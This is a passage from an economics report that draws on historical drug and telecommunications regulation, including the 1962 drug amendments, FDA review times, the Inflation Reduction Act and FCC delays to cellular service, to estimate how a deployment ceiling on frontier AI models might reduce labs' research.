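Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, output per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This suggests that one factor was reducing drug research productivity in both countries and another was affecting the United States. The extra American fall came entirely at the start. After 1962–66, British productivity fell faster, and it dropped by more than half when Britain introduced its own stricter rules in the early 1970s. Both patterns would be expected if proving effectiveness was expensive.

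The comparison could exaggerate the difference because it begins with only two years of British data, close to the peak in American introductions. A regression on American data from the 1950s to 1974 is less prone to this problem. Grabowski and colleagues assumed that without the amendments, American productivity after 1960 would have declined at the British rate, about 15% a year in their basic version. On that assumption, the amendments multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. The true effect may be larger, since British companies also developed drugs for the American market and American rules probably caused some of their decline.

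It is much less clear that companies did less research. American spending on drug research rose severalfold while the number of new drugs fell, partly because companies had to pay for more tests. Research did become less profitable. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that its pre-tax return fell from 22.8% in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972, and they thought that much of the adjustment in spending might still be to come. Their direct estimates of regulation's effect on spending usually had the expected sign but were often not statistically significant. The number of products launched is therefore a poor measure of how much research an industry does. It would be even worse for AI labs under a ceiling, because the ceiling would limit launches by design.

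### Launching abroad first

American companies also changed where they launched their drugs. Before 1962, they introduced most of their discoveries at home first. Grabowski and colleagues found that after 1962, a steadily rising share of American discoveries reached British patients before American ones, or never reached American patients at all. American companies also did much more of their research in Britain and other countries in the 1970s.

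William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, called the resulting delay for American patients a "drug lag". It was longer for heart drugs, whose benefits are hard to prove, than for antibiotics, which are easier to test.

The move abroad took years. American law made it difficult to export a drug that the FDA was still reviewing, so a company that wanted to launch in Britain first needed a factory outside the United States. Even if it ran trials abroad, it still needed American ones, because the FDA had historically refused to accept foreign trials as proof. An AI lab could serve foreign customers over the internet without building facilities abroad, so a similar shift could happen much faster unless the ceiling also covered exports.

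Foreign launches did not make up for the lost American ones. The number of American discoveries introduced in Britain fell sharply during the 1960s, even as companies launched more of them there first. Peltzman argues that companies developed many drugs for both markets together and dropped them altogether when American approval became too expensive. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, but Britain's total was also falling. A ceiling in a large market can therefore push some launches abroad while reducing the worldwide number.

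### Faster reviews after 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, by contrast, aimed to make reviews faster. It let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications and in return set targets for how quickly the agency should act. The fees paid for more reviewers. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added.

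Vernon, Golec and colleagues (2009), in *An exploratory study of FDA new drug review times*, used a survey of seven large American companies covering 1990 to 1999 to test whether faster approval led to more research. After allowing for differences in profitability and cash flow, a 10% cut in approval times was associated with a 1.4–2.0% increase in research spending. For the seven companies, this implied that the 1992 law had raised research spending by 5.0–7.2%, or $3.2–4.6bn in 2005 prices.

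This is a modest response. If the same relationship had held in the 1960s, the increase in approval times from seven to 27 months would have reduced research spending by about 17–24%. This extrapolation is very uncertain because the estimate comes from seven companies in another decade, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence that the 1962 amendments reduced the number of new drugs far more than they reduced research.

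The law may not deserve all the credit. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times were already falling by 1.7% a year. *Measuring the Pace of New Drug Development in the User Fee ERA* (2000) adds that although approvals had become much faster, the total time a drug needed to reach the market had hardly changed. A company deciding whether to start a project cares about the total time, so the law may have improved its prospects less than the shorter reviews suggest.

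*Regulatory review time and pharmaceutical research and development* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) measured the number of drugs in development instead of spending. For each disease category, it compared the number of drugs under development in 2006 with the FDA's review times for drugs approved between 1999 and 2005, which averaged 466 days. According to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, a category with twice the review time had about six fewer drugs in development, or one fewer for every 78 extra days. The study controlled for development costs and market size. Even so, drugs for some diseases may be hard both to develop and to review, and companies had started many of the 2006 projects long before they could have known the review times in the study.

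### The cost of going first

Licensing may burden the first applicant more than those who follow. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied high-risk medical devices, such as the stents that hold arteries open. Using approvals from 1977 to 2007, she compared the first product in each new category with the first competitor to follow it. The pioneers spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in review. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, an advantage for early entrants.

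The extra wait adds about $6.7m to the $94m average cost of bringing such a device to market, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study*. It also uses up 16–21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. The share of companies with little money was 25–52% lower among pioneers than among followers, which suggests they avoid going first. Stern found that the delays had little to do with how new the technology was. The Smith School article attributes them to uncertainty about regulation.

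If AI licensing worked the same way, the lab with the most capable model would have to find out what evidence the authority would accept, and its competitors could learn from the result. Rival models often appear within weeks of each other, so a review seven months longer than its competitors' would erase the leader's head start, and labs would have less reason to release models to the public first.

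Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied cases in which the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of medical device but not others. The number and quality of new technologies rose in the affected types relative to the others, most strongly among small and inexperienced companies. Strict approval rules may therefore favour large, established companies, which can wait more easily.

### Long trials and the direction of research

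A wait before sale can also change which products companies try to develop. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, tested this on cancer drugs. To win approval, a company usually has to show that patients live longer. This takes little time when most patients would otherwise die within months, but many years when most survive. A private company paid for a three-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for an early stage of the disease.

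Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 to the survival rates of 201 groups of patients, defined by type of cancer and how far it had spread. A five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, about 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, and fewer than 500 for cancer prevention.

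Patients who are likely to die soon may need new drugs more, or their cancers may be easier to study. Blood cancers help test these explanations because the FDA often accepts a surrogate endpoint for them, an early sign such as a change in blood cell counts, in place of longer survival. Trials can then be short even when patients live for many years. At the same survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers, or 59–78% more after adjusting for market size. The number of blood cancer trials did not fall as survival rates rose. Among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers had no more trials than the rest, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are simply easier to study.

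The link between long waits and fewer trials was stronger for private funding than for public funding, even though publicly funded researchers would also prefer quick results, other things being equal. The funder was unknown for about half the trials. Budish and colleagues suggest that private funders avoid long trials because managers may care too much about early profits, and because a patent usually runs from the date of invention, so a long trial uses up years in which a company can sell without competition. Budish and colleagues estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits.

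AI labs rarely depend on patents to keep competitors away, but a model's commercial lead also runs out while it awaits approval. A lab required to provide long-term evidence of safety would have a reason to favour models it could clear quickly, perhaps narrower ones or small improvements on an approved model. The blood-cancer results suggest that an authority could reduce this bias by accepting early indicators, provided that they predict safety.

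### What an unapproved drug is worth

A drug that the FDA has not approved earns its maker almost nothing in the United States. The company can launch it abroad or sell the rights, and it may learn something useful from the trials. But it cannot use the drug in its own laboratories, as an AI lab can use an unreleased model, so the drug industry matches the factory example without internal use.

The drug evidence therefore probably overstates how much a ceiling would reduce research at a lab that can use its own models well. Faster competition in AI is a reason to think the evidence understates the reduction, since a patent can protect a drug for years after approval, while a model that waits seven months for permission may already be out of date.

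## Market size and price limits in medicines

A deployment ceiling reduces what a lab expects to earn from its next model. Expected sales of medicines have often risen or fallen for reasons outside drug companies' control, and economists have measured how research responded. Their usual measure is the elasticity of innovation, the percentage by which innovation changes when expected revenue changes by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5, an industry that expects 10% less revenue will produce 5% fewer new drugs.

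The better studies estimate how much drug research responds to market size by using changes in demand that the research did not cause. Comparing drugs that sell well with drugs that sell badly would not show this, because a good drug creates its own market.

### How drug research responds to demand

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American population to study how market size affects the development of new drugs. They worked out how much each age group spent on each of 33 categories of drug and assumed that this pattern stayed the same from 1970 to 2000. The potential market for a category then changed only with the number and incomes of people in each age group. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for young people's drugs shrank and the market for middle-aged people's drugs grew.

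Acemoglu and Linn found that when the potential market for a drug category was 1% larger, companies introduced about 4% more new non-generic drugs. Actual spending also rose by about 4%, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to spending, with an elasticity of 1 to 1.5. Launches of the most original drugs responded to the size of the market at launch and five years later. Since a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, companies must have anticipated demand 10 to 20 years ahead. However, ageing is unusually easy to foresee, and a lab would have much less warning of a ceiling.

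In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), Finkelstein studied three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. In 1986, the government protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits over side effects. In 1991, it recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine. In 1993, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination. Vaccine research was growing anyway, so Finkelstein compared these vaccines with others that the policies did not affect.

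The policies led to a 2.5-fold increase in new clinical trials for the six diseases. Each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue increased yearly investment by about six cents. The increase in trials began about a year after each policy and lasted until the data ended in 1999. Finkelstein found no effect on earlier stages of research, which she measured by animal tests and patents, although her data on these were less reliable.

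Blume-Kohout and Sood (2013) examined Medicare's prescription drug coverage, which Congress passed in 2003 and which began in 2006. The coverage increased demand for Alzheimer's drugs far more than for contraceptives, so they compared 49 drug classes according to how much of each class Medicare patients used. *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues, 2025), a review of this literature, reports their results. In 2004–05, before the coverage began, the number of drugs entering Phase 1, the first stage of trials in people, was 26% above its expected trend. By 2008–10 it was 51% above. These figures imply an elasticity of 2.4 to 4.7 for Phase 1 trials, and the estimate for new drug launches was 2.8.

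Other studies of the same coverage found limits to the response. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins found no effect on underlying biomedical research in the decade after the coverage began. *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation* found more trials of biotechnology products, but no increase in drugs for rare diseases or in drugs that the FDA reviewed faster because they met an important need. Companies may have responded mainly with later-stage work on less important products.

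The lowest estimate comes from Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*. They used sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 and counted new drugs on the world market. They used national income and the number of deaths from each group of diseases to isolate changes in demand that new drugs did not cause. Their preferred elasticity was 0.23, which implies that the industry needs about $2.5bn of extra revenue for each additional drug. Pfizer helped to fund a research institute to which two of the four economists belonged, but a drug company would not want a low elasticity, since it suggests that price cuts do little harm to research.

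### Why the estimates differ so widely

Part of the gap exists because the studies counted different things. Trials are an input to research, and Dubois and colleagues point out that the extra trials in a growing market may succeed less often. If so, the number of trials can rise much faster than the number of useful drugs.

Companies earn higher margins in the United States than elsewhere, so losing a dollar of American sales should reduce research more than losing a dollar of global sales. The United States accounted for about 40% of revenue in the study by Dubois and colleagues. If only American revenue affected research, their estimated elasticity of 0.23 would correspond to an American elasticity of 0.58. Filson and colleagues add that the study had to reconstruct many years of sales from later data, which could also have made the estimate too low.

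The response also changes over time. In an earlier model by Filson (2012), abolishing price controls everywhere almost triples the number of research programmes at first. Companies then realise that these programmes will produce competing drugs, and the number settles at about 50% above its original level. The initial increase is therefore about four times the lasting one. Blume-Kohout and Sood measured only the first few years after Medicare's coverage began, so their high estimate may be weak evidence of the long-run response.

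Large price cuts also have disproportionate effects. A 2007 simulation by Abbott and Vernon implies an elasticity of about 0.6 for price cuts of 10–25% and 1.4 for cuts of 40–50%. A company normally sets the price that earns it the most profit, so a slightly lower price reduces its profit very little. If a regulator pushes the price down to the cost of production, profit disappears and research stops, even though the price has fallen by less than 100%. The factory with a ceiling on its income had a similar threshold.

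An elasticity can be meaningless when a market starts from almost nothing. The hepatitis B recommendation raised infant vaccination from nearly zero to about 90%, while new trials rose from 1.25 to 3.25 a year. Because the percentage increase in vaccination was so large, the ordinary formula gives an elasticity of about zero, even though trials more than doubled. A new kind of AI product with few existing sales would present the same problem.

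After adjusting for these differences, Filson and colleagues put the typical long-run elasticity of innovation with respect to American revenue between 0.25 and 1.5. The estimates they consider include one of about 1 from Filson's own model. They acknowledge that a sceptic could reasonably question every estimate, but in all the studies they consider credible, lower expected revenue reduces innovation.

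Economists disagree more about which kind of research falls. In Filson's model, a price cut mainly discourages the search for new compounds, because a company with a promising compound has already paid to discover it and usually continues developing it. Studies by Finkelstein and by Byrski and colleagues found instead that development responded to demand but earlier research did not. Government and university funding may explain some of this, since it supports much early medical research and does not depend on drug sales. Frontier labs pay for most of their own early research, so they may not show the same pattern.

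### The Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act, enacted in August 2022, offers a test of whether companies redirect research when a price limit affects one type of product sooner than another. The law lets Medicare negotiate the prices of certain drugs it spends heavily on, up to a legal maximum. Medicare may select a small-molecule drug, usually a pill, seven years after FDA approval, but must wait 11 years for a biologic, a drug made with living cells, such as an antibody. The negotiated price takes effect about two years after selection, so a company can set its own price for nine years on a small-molecule drug and 13 years on a biologic. Drug companies call this difference the "pill penalty".

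The rule could particularly affect further research into drugs already on sale. Companies often test an approved drug against additional diseases. *Early impact of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Zheng, Patterson and Campbell, 2025) cites evidence that, for recent small-molecule cancer drugs, 46% of approvals for additional uses came at least seven years after the first approval. After an approval that late, a company would have little time to sell the drug for its new use before Medicare could lower the price.

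#### The official forecast

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, predicted in 2022 that the law's drug-pricing provisions would slightly reduce the number of new drugs. It expected about 1,300 new drugs over 30 years without the law and about 13 fewer with it. Of those 13, one would be lost in the first decade, five in the second and seven in the third. The loss grows because most drugs that would reach the market in the first decade were already in development.

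The CBO published its model in 2021. In a test of a harsher policy, an 18% fall in expected industry profits led to 8% fewer new drugs a year by the third decade, an elasticity of about 0.45. At that rate, a 1% fall in new drugs corresponds to a fall of just over 2% in expected profits.

Filson and colleagues argue that the model underestimates the response because it assumes that lower prices have no effect on research before human trials, and that a price cut for the most profitable drugs discourages only companies that already expect to have such a drug. But the forecast depends as much on the size of the revenue loss as on the elasticity. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, a 2% fall in profits would reduce the number of new drugs by about 3%, or roughly 40 over the 30 years.

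#### Industry-funded studies

The largest estimates of harm come from industry-funded research. *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026), from the National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), an industry research body, counted company-funded trials of approved drugs from July 2014 to June 2025. The monthly number fell by 36.6% after the law, from 144 to 92. Government-funded trials, which the law should not have affected, fell by 28.3%. Some of that fall continued an earlier decline, and NPC found a clear break in August 2022 only in the company-funded trials. Still, the comparison suggests that the law caused much less than the full 36.6% drop.

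NPC's choice of trials could also exaggerate the fall, because NPC included only drugs that had FDA approval by March 2026. A drug in trials in 2016 had ten years to win approval, while a drug in trials in 2024 had two. The sample therefore omits recent trials of drugs that will be approved later, and would show a decline even if companies had changed nothing.

Zheng and colleagues at NPC also compared the two types of cancer drug and found that trials of small-molecule drugs fell by 45.3% between the periods before and after the law, while trials of biologics fell by 32.5%. The difference was wider when they compared only the year before the law with the latest year in their data. Small-molecule trials fell by 43.6%, while the 8.4% fall for biologics was too small to distinguish from chance. This is some of the best evidence for redirection, because rising interest rates and the end of the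 pandemic should have affected both types.

The 2026 update weakens the evidence that companies were moving from small-molecule drugs to biologics. With ten more months of data included, it shows that monthly trials fell 40.7% for small-molecule drugs and 36.3% for biologics over the whole period. NPC reports that small-molecule drugs lost an extra 3.4 trials a month, but they also started with more. Its totals imply about 24 small-molecule and 17 biologic trials a month before the law. If both had fallen by 36.3%, small-molecule drugs would still have lost about 2.4 more trials a month than biologics. That leaves only about one trial a month as evidence of a shift.

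Early-stage funding appears to have moved further. A study by the consultancy Vital Transformation (Business Wire, 2025) found that investment in small-molecule drugs at companies worth less than $2bn had fallen by 68% since lawmakers introduced the bill. The median investment in diseases of older people fell by 74%. BioCentury's *IRA diverting early-stage investment from Medicare, small molecules* (2025) reports that the industry funded the analysis and that investors had moved money towards biologics. The bill appeared in September 2021, near the peak of a boom in biotechnology investment, so part of the fall would probably have happened without it.

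#### Independent studies

University researchers have found much less change in the industry as a whole. So-Yeon Kang of Georgetown University and her colleagues examined company-funded trials from 2015 to 2024 of all drugs, including unapproved ones. In an interview for Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey*, she said the total number of new trials had remained stable. Companies with drugs in the negotiations started fewer trials, but other companies started more, which offset the decline.

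Negotiated prices did not take effect until 2026, so the affected companies must have acted on forecasts. Kang suggested that selection for negotiation removed their uncertainty about future revenue, so they could revise their plans years before the prices changed. Labs might similarly change their research as soon as a ceiling is certain, even if it does not yet limit deployment.

NPC objects that counting all trials worldwide hides changes in the areas that the law affects first. The criticism is fair, and both findings could be correct, since companies may have done less work on old drugs and more on new ones. But *The Inflation Reduction Act and Drug Development* (2025), an earlier paper by NPC's own researchers, found a broad decline in trials of approved drugs, of 42.7% at the 20 largest companies and 35.7% at all others. If the negotiations were the main cause, the difference between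 the two groups would probably be bigger, because smaller companies own fewer of the best-selling drugs that Medicare selects.

*Sustaining pharmaceutical innovation after the Inflation Reduction Act*, from Bentley University, found that research spending, investment in biotechnology, drug licensing and purchases of companies with drugs in trials were all higher in the six quarters after the law passed than in the six before. They might have risen further without the law, however. FREOPP, a think tank, estimated in *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Is Having a Minimal Impact on Pharma R&D* that negotiation put at risk less than 0.5% of innovative drug development at the affected companies. The estimate considered only the first ten drugs, and Medicare selects more each year.

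Even before the law, companies also had reasons to prefer biologics. *Revenue Differences Between Top-Selling Small-Molecule Drugs and Biologics in Medicare* (Vogel, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) compared drugs that would have qualified for negotiation. After nine years on the American market, the median biologic had earned $4.3bn and the median small-molecule drug $2.4bn. Years 10 to 13, the four extra years that biologics receive, accounted for 27% of a small-molecule drug's value over its first 13 years. If negotiation halved all revenue in those years, the drug would lose about 13% of that value. The true loss is usually smaller, because Medicare is only one buyer. Such a loss makes it hard to explain a fall of 40% or more in small-molecule trials, unless research on new uses for old drugs is far more sensitive to revenue than other research.

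The evidence for a move from small-molecule drugs to biologics is therefore suggestive but weak, and most of it comes from the drug industry. Kang's evidence that work moved from affected companies to unaffected ones is stronger. A deployment ceiling that constrains only some AI labs could likewise reduce their research without reducing the AI industry's total.

#### Changes to the rule

The drug industry has asked Congress to give small-molecule drugs the same 11 years as biologics before Medicare can select them for price negotiation. President Trump endorsed a change in an executive order in April 2025. The U.S. Senate's *EPIC Act of 2025* (2025) would give both types of drug 11 years, for prices that take effect from 2028. A preliminary CBO estimate put the cost at about $10bn over a decade, according to Axios (2025). KFF's *The Effect of Delaying the Selection of Small Molecule Drugs*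 found that 13 of the first 25 drugs Medicare selected would not have been eligible under the longer period. As of June 2026, the Senate bill had not moved since its referral to committee in March 2025.

Congress did make a narrower change in July 2025, widening the law's exemption for drugs that treat only rare diseases. In November 2026, Medicare's administrators wrote the negotiation system into permanent regulations (Kansteiner 2026, *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA*). Later that month they set prices for 13 more drugs (Gardner 2026, *Medicare sets 2028 prices for 13 new drugs under Biden-era law*).

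China's government negotiates large discounts on new drugs and in return adds them to public insurance, which enlarges their market. Liu, Lu and colleagues found in *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) that this policy increased trials by 0.56 per disease a year. Companies appear to have responded to expected revenue, not to price alone. A lab might similarly accept a ceiling without cutting research if the government promised to buy enough of the restricted model.

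### A ceiling that removes 30% of public revenue

If a ceiling removes 30% of the revenue a lab expects from the public, capability work would fall by 7.5% (0.25 × 30%) with an elasticity of 0.25, or by 45% (1.5 × 30%) with an elasticity of 1.5.

The fall is smaller if the lab also values its models for other reasons. If public sales make up 60% of the value it expects from new models, and internal use and government contracts make up the rest, losing 30% of public revenue removes only 18% of the total value. The table shows both cases and converts each fall into a delay, assuming that the lab's research compute would otherwise have tripled every year, roughly as fast as OpenAI's spending on compute has grown.

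| Share of expected value from public sales | Elasticity | Fall in capability work | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 7.5% | 26 days |
| 100% | 1.5 | 45% | 6.5 months |
| 60% | 0.25 | 4.5% | 15 days |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 3.4 months |

Even with the largest of these falls, the lab's research would still grow from one year to the next. A lab that would have gone from 100 units of research compute to 300 would reach 165 instead.

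The two elasticities differ sixfold, and the true answer could lie outside that range. Most of the studies measured how many drugs companies tested or launched, whereas the table applies the elasticity to research compute. The long-run estimates describe adjustments over decades. A lab could cut research much sooner because its products may be out of date within months, but long contracts for compute would slow its response.

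In Filson's model, high research costs make companies more sensitive to lost revenue, while barriers to entry make them less sensitive, because a company with few rivals can lose some profit and still find its projects worthwhile. Frontier labs have high research costs and few rivals, but having few rivals gives less protection to a lab that barely breaks even, because it has little profit to lose.

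The lost 30% would also come entirely from models above the threshold. The average elasticity could therefore understate how much labs would cut work on stronger models meant for sale, and overstate how much they would cut work on permitted ones.

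## Telephone services held back by regulators

Studies of medicines mostly measure how research changes when companies expect to earn less. In American telecommunications, regulators held back two services, cellular telephones and voice messaging, after the technology was ready. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio frequencies and interstate telephone services, caused much of the delay. Economists have since estimated what customers lost and studied whether companies created fewer services under strict rules.

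### Two services that waited

Cellular technology was ready for use in the early 1970s, according to *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997). American service began only in late 1983, in Chicago. A cellular network needs radio frequencies, and the FCC could not decide who should have them. AT&T, which had invented the technology and dominated the American telephone business, argued that a single company in each city would use the frequencies most efficiently. Potential rivals wanted AT&T kept out, because cellular telephones might one day compete with its wired network.

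In the early 1980s the FCC decided to license two cellular companies in each metropolitan area. It gave one licence to the local telephone company and planned hearings to award the other. When the hearings seemed likely to become legally complicated, it encouraged applicants to form partnerships, and it later used lotteries to award licences in smaller areas. Hausman puts the whole delay at seven to ten years. Meanwhile, companies in Scandinavia and Japan launched cellular services using equipment invented at AT&T's research laboratory. Hausman thinks the American delay might have been longer without pressure from these launches.

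Voice messaging stores callers' messages in the telephone network, so that customers don't need an answering machine. In 1981 AT&T asked to offer it as part of its ordinary local service. The FCC feared that AT&T would subsidise the new service with income from its local monopoly, and insisted that AT&T keep the two separate. AT&T replied that the redesign this required would take three years and cost a lot. A few months later, the court judgment that broke up AT&T barred its former local companies from offering "information services", including voice messaging. The FCC had expected other companies to serve households and small businesses, but none did.

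Both restrictions eased in 1988, and the local companies launched voice messaging in 1990, five to seven years late by Hausman's estimate. The rules were still not settled. According to a 1990 FCC document, a federal appeals court had overturned the agency's decision to replace separate subsidiaries with lighter safeguards.

Both delays affected AT&T like a licensing requirement with no deadline for a decision. Competitors could take part in the FCC's proceedings and had a commercial reason to prolong them. Rival labs would have the same reason to object to each other's models if an authority had to approve each one.

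### What the delays cost customers

To value a service that nobody could buy, Hausman used an idea the economist John Hicks published in 1940. Hicks treated a missing product as if its price were just high enough that nobody buys it, a level economists call the virtual price. Once the product goes on sale for less, a customer who would have paid $12 a month and pays $8 gains $4. Customers lose the sum of these gains, called the consumer surplus, while a regulator keeps the product off the market.

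Hausman estimated demand for voice messaging from sales in 18 states between 1991 and 1994, where monthly prices ranged from $2.80 to $11. Strong demand can raise prices, so he used prices in other states to isolate price differences caused by the cost of the technology. He found that a 1% higher price reduced subscriptions by about 1.6%.

The simplest version of Hausman's calculation assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The average price is $8 a month, and at about $13 nobody would subscribe. The keenest subscriber therefore gains $5 a month, the most reluctant gains nothing, and the average gain is $2.50. For 16 million subscribers, that is $480m a year. Hausman's main estimate is $1.27bn, because it uses a demand curve on which a few customers would pay much more than $13.

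Hausman estimated that customers gained about $24bn a year from cellular telephones if demand is drawn as a straight line, and about $50bn if it is drawn as a curve. He also estimated what customers lost in 1983, when the service could already have been ten years old. Assuming it would have cost 50% more than in 1994, he put the 1983 loss at $33.5bn in 1994 prices, or $16.7bn if demand had also been half as strong. He put the total cost of the cellular delay at close to $100bn.

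The main weakness of the method is that it depends on how many people would pay prices that no company has ever charged. Ariel Pakes, an economist who commented on the paper, pointed out that the result depends mostly on the assumed shape of the demand curve. For cellular telephones, the curve implies an infinite gain, so Hausman counted only the part below the 1985 price. Pakes trusted the straight-line estimates more, because it is easy to believe that the keenest customer would pay an extra $5 for voice messaging. He thought Hausman's estimate of about $1bn for one year of the voice-messaging delay was, if anything, too low.

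Hausman also raised his lower estimate for cellular telephones from $24bn to $31bn, which looks like a mistake. He argued that the straight line implies a virtual price of only $97 a month, although some customers were already paying $125. But his $24bn matches about 42 million subscribers gaining an average of half of $97 a month. The $97 therefore seems to be the gain to the customer willing to pay the most, on top of the average bill of $49. The virtual price would then be about $146, which is above $125, so his reason for raising the estimate would no longer hold.

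Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, questioned the costs Hausman assumed. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. Spread over three years, as in Hausman's estimates, that is $72 a month in 1983 and $7 in 1991, so the early handset alone would have cost more than the later service. An earlier launch might have brought handset prices down sooner, but a price only 50% higher than the later one still looks too low for the 1970s.

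Rosston added that the delay had some benefits. The FCC's decisions in 1974 and 1975 would have given the frequencies to a single operator, so the delay allowed two operators to compete. He also suggested that the FCC might have withheld permission for voice messaging to push AT&T into opening its network to competitors. Hausman replied that this bargaining harmed consumers.

Even the low estimates of customers' losses are large, but they are a poor guide to how much a company loses. Shortly before its breakup, AT&T predicted that the United States would have about one million cellular subscribers by 1999, but the country had 42 million by the end of 1996. Because AT&T expected so few customers, the delay gave it little reason to change its research plans.

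### New services under stricter and lighter rules

Hausman's estimates take the invention as given. James Prieger examined whether regulation also affects how many services companies create. His paper *Regulation, Innovation, and the Introduction of New Telecommunications Services* (2002) studies a period when the FCC applied lighter rules. The first part of his statistical model estimates how often companies create new services, and the second how long regulation delays each one. This let him compare the number of services companies created during the lighter period with the number his model predicts under the stricter rules.

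Companies created 60–99% more services than the model predicted. Accounting for both creation and delay, Prieger estimated that companies would have introduced 62% more services to consumers under the lighter rules. If regulation had only delayed finished services, removing the delay would have led to earlier launches without increasing the number of services created.

An earlier study, Prieger (2001), *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services*, found a larger effect in Indiana. The state had used rate-of-return regulation, which sets a telephone company's prices so that it earns an approved percentage on its capital. After Indiana adopted lighter regulation, the company created services three times as fast and approval delays almost disappeared. The company may have introduced up to 12 times as many services as it would have under the old rules. *A model for regulated product innovation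 and introduction with application to telecommunications* also found that companies created more services under price caps, which limit prices instead of profits, than under rate-of-return regulation.

The Indiana reform sped up approval, but it probably also let the company keep more of the profit from a successful service. A deployment ceiling resembles only the approval rule, so Prieger's study of the FCC is the better comparison. However, that study depends on a forecast, as Peltzman's estimate for medicines did. If technology or demand improved unusually fast while regulation was lighter, the estimated effect would include services that lighter regulation did not cause. Companies may also have saved up services for that period, which would exaggerate the lasting effect.

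Another limitation of counting services is that a minor calling feature counts as much as voice messaging. A company can also create many services by adapting technology that it or its suppliers already have, so twice as many new services need not mean twice as much research. *The Rules of the Road or Roadblocks on the Information Highway?*, a literature review by Prieger and Heil (2008), reports a consensus that lighter regulation encourages both new products and cheaper ways of making existing ones. This consensus supports the direction of Prieger's results more than their size.

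### Compulsory sharing as a free option

Other rules let telephone companies sell their services but reduced what they could earn from their networks. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. Regulators based the rent on what an efficient new network would cost to build, not on what the owner had paid.

In the study that Verizon commissioned, Pindyck argues that this underpays the owner in two ways. First, equipment prices fall, so a company that bought a switch for $1m may find two years later that the rent reflects a price of $800,000. Second, the owner bears the risk of weak demand, because it has already paid for the network, while a competitor can lease it when demand is strong and stay away when it is weak. The competitor gets this valuable option for nothing, though the owner gave up its own option to wait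 when it built the network. Verizon had an interest in this argument because it was one of the companies that had to share their networks.

Suppose a network costs $1,000 and will be worth $1,500 if demand is strong or $700 if it is weak, with equal probability. Its expected value is $1,100, so a company that can't postpone the decision should build it. Now suppose competitors may lease the whole network at cost. They do so only if demand is strong, so the owner gets $1,000 in that case and $700 if demand is weak. The expected value falls to $850, and the company does not build. Even if competitors leased only half the network when demand was strong, the expected value would be $975, and the company still would not build.

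A capability ceiling can be similarly one-sided, because it bars only the best models from public sale, while the lab still pays the full cost of a disappointing one.

Sharing discourages investment more when the missing payment is larger, and critics of the rule disagree widely about its size. Pindyck (2005), *Pricing Capital Under Mandatory Unbundling and Facilities Sharing*, which also came partly from a Verizon-commissioned study, estimated that regulators should add up to 4.5 percentage points to the owner's assumed cost of capital of about 13%. For equipment that lasts 14 years, the full 4.5 points would raise the yearly rent on $1,000 of capital by 23%, from $159 to about $195. Hausman, who had testified for the local telephone companies, calculated that regulators should more than triple the part of the price that covers irreversible investment.

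Rosston objected that the FCC's method already let state regulators account for risk, for example through faster depreciation or a higher cost of capital. Pindyck's proposal works the same way. Sharing at a high enough rent would not penalise the owner, so their dispute is partly about how regulators applied the rule.

American investment figures do not settle the question. According to Pindyck, the local companies' investment grew strongly from 1996 to 2000, fell to about its 1990 level by 2002, adjusted for inflation, and fell again in 2003. The timing fits his argument, since sharing became significant only around 1999, but the fall also coincided with the collapse of the telecommunications boom. Pindyck cites several studies that found overall gains from sharing and several that found reduced investment. A federal appeals court struck down the American sharing requirements in 2004.

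### European networks

European countries adopted sharing rules at different times, which allows a broader comparison. Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, followed more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European Union countries from 1997 to 2006. They scored each country on five regulatory measures that gave competitors access to the former monopoly's network, such as full control of a customer's line. They measured investment by changes in the value of companies' land, buildings and equipment.

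A simple regression found no significant effect of regulation on investment. Grajek and Röller argue that investment also affects regulation, because regulators tend to make access easier where the former monopoly has built more. To isolate the effect of regulation, they used the strictness of rules in similar countries and the political positions of governments, which affect regulation but, they assumed, don't directly affect telephone investment. With this method, they found that stricter sharing rules reduced the former monopolies' infrastructure and increased the total infrastructure of new competitors.

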